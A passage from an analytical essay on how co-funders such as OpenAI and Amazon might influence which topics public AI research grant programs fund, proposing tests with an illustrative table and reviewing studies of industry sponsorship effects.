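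### The call, the applicants or the selection

Suppose the gap is real. The call may have invited more proposals on deceptive models, the program may have attracted researchers who already studied them, or the people who chose the projects may have preferred them. The list of winners looks the same in all three cases. The number of proposals on each topic would narrow it down:

| Program | Proposals on the topic | Success rate on the topic | Success rate on other topics |
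|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison program | 100 of 500 (20%) | 20 of 100 (20%) | 80 of 400 (20%) |
| Co-funded program, if the gap arose before selection | 40 of 100 (40%) | 8 of 40 (20%) | 12 of 60 (20%) |
| Co-funded program, if the gap arose in selection | 20 of 100 (20%) | 8 of 20 (40%) | 12 of 80 (15%) |

If the selection made the difference, the scores on rejected proposals would help explain how. Proposals on deceptive models may have scored higher because they were better or because reviewers liked the subject. If they won more often than other proposals with the same scores, whoever made the award decisions favored them. But an official might have done that to balance the portfolio, without considering the co-funder.

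If the gap arose earlier, it is harder to tell whether the call or the mix of applicants caused it. A co-funder's name can attract its former grantees and deter its critics even if the call's wording stays the same, and scientists seldom move far from their earlier work for a grant. The Alignment Project offers one way to isolate the effect of the wording, because UK AISI described some research areas in much more detail than others. If the areas described in detail drew a larger share of applications than the number of researchers in each field would predict, the text probably influenced what people proposed.

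OpenAI's money came too late to affect the first call or the pool of applicants, so it could have influenced only which proposals were selected. Any effect on topics would have to appear among the projects that the extra money made possible. With a dated ranking of the shortlist, an outsider could check whether the institute continued down the list or skipped some proposals to fund others.

Both agencies could make these tests possible without publishing any rejected proposals. Applicants to the Alignment Project had to choose a priority area, so the institute already has a topic for each of its more than 800 applications. It could publish the number in each area for all applications, the 101 on the shortlist and the 60 winners. The NSF would have to sort its proposals by topic itself, but it was willing to give Amazon summary counts of the Fairness in AI proposals.

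### What larger studies have found

*The Influence of Industry Sponsorship on the Research Agenda* (Fabbri et al., 2018) reviewed 36 studies of how company money affects the choice of research topics. Nineteen compared the topics of projects with different sponsors and showed that companies tend to favor work on products and activities that can be sold. Seven used internal company documents, which revealed strategies for reshaping whole fields to support an industry's legal and political positions. The other ten surveyed or interviewed researchers, most of whom were aware that sponsors could influence their priorities.

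The 19 comparisons have the same weakness as the method described above, since researchers who like commercial topics may seek out commercial sponsors. The seven document studies give stronger evidence of intent. But the review mostly covers companies that sponsored research themselves, often in health, rather than companies that paid part of the cost of a public program while officials picked the projects. It gives a good reason to look for a commercial tilt in Fairness in AI, but it doesn't estimate how large a tilt to expect. It also has little bearing on foundations that have nothing to sell.

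In *Cutting the Innovation Engine*, Babina and colleagues (2023) better separate cause from effect. They linked grant records from 22 American universities to patents, publications and census data on careers, and followed researchers whose narrow field had suffered a large, temporary cut in federal funding, which an individual researcher could hardly have caused. Private money replaced part of the lost federal funding. The researchers published less and founded fewer high-tech companies but patented more. The lost papers tended to be the more basic and better ones, and the extra patents more often belonged to private companies.

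The study measures what happens when private money replaces public money, but a co-funder's money usually adds to public money. The findings would apply more directly if an agency used a co-funder's gift as a reason to cut its own spending. The study also focuses more on what researchers produced and who owned it than on which subjects they chose. Fairness in AI required grantees to publish promptly and release their code, which would have prevented some of the effects the study found.

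No study of either kind seems to exist for AI safety grants, and the programs are probably still too few and too small for one. A researcher could start by combining the NSF's co-funded programs from several fields and comparing their awards with those from the years before each partnership. Thirty programs with 20 awards each would provide 600 projects, enough to detect a much smaller shift in topics than any single AI safety program could.
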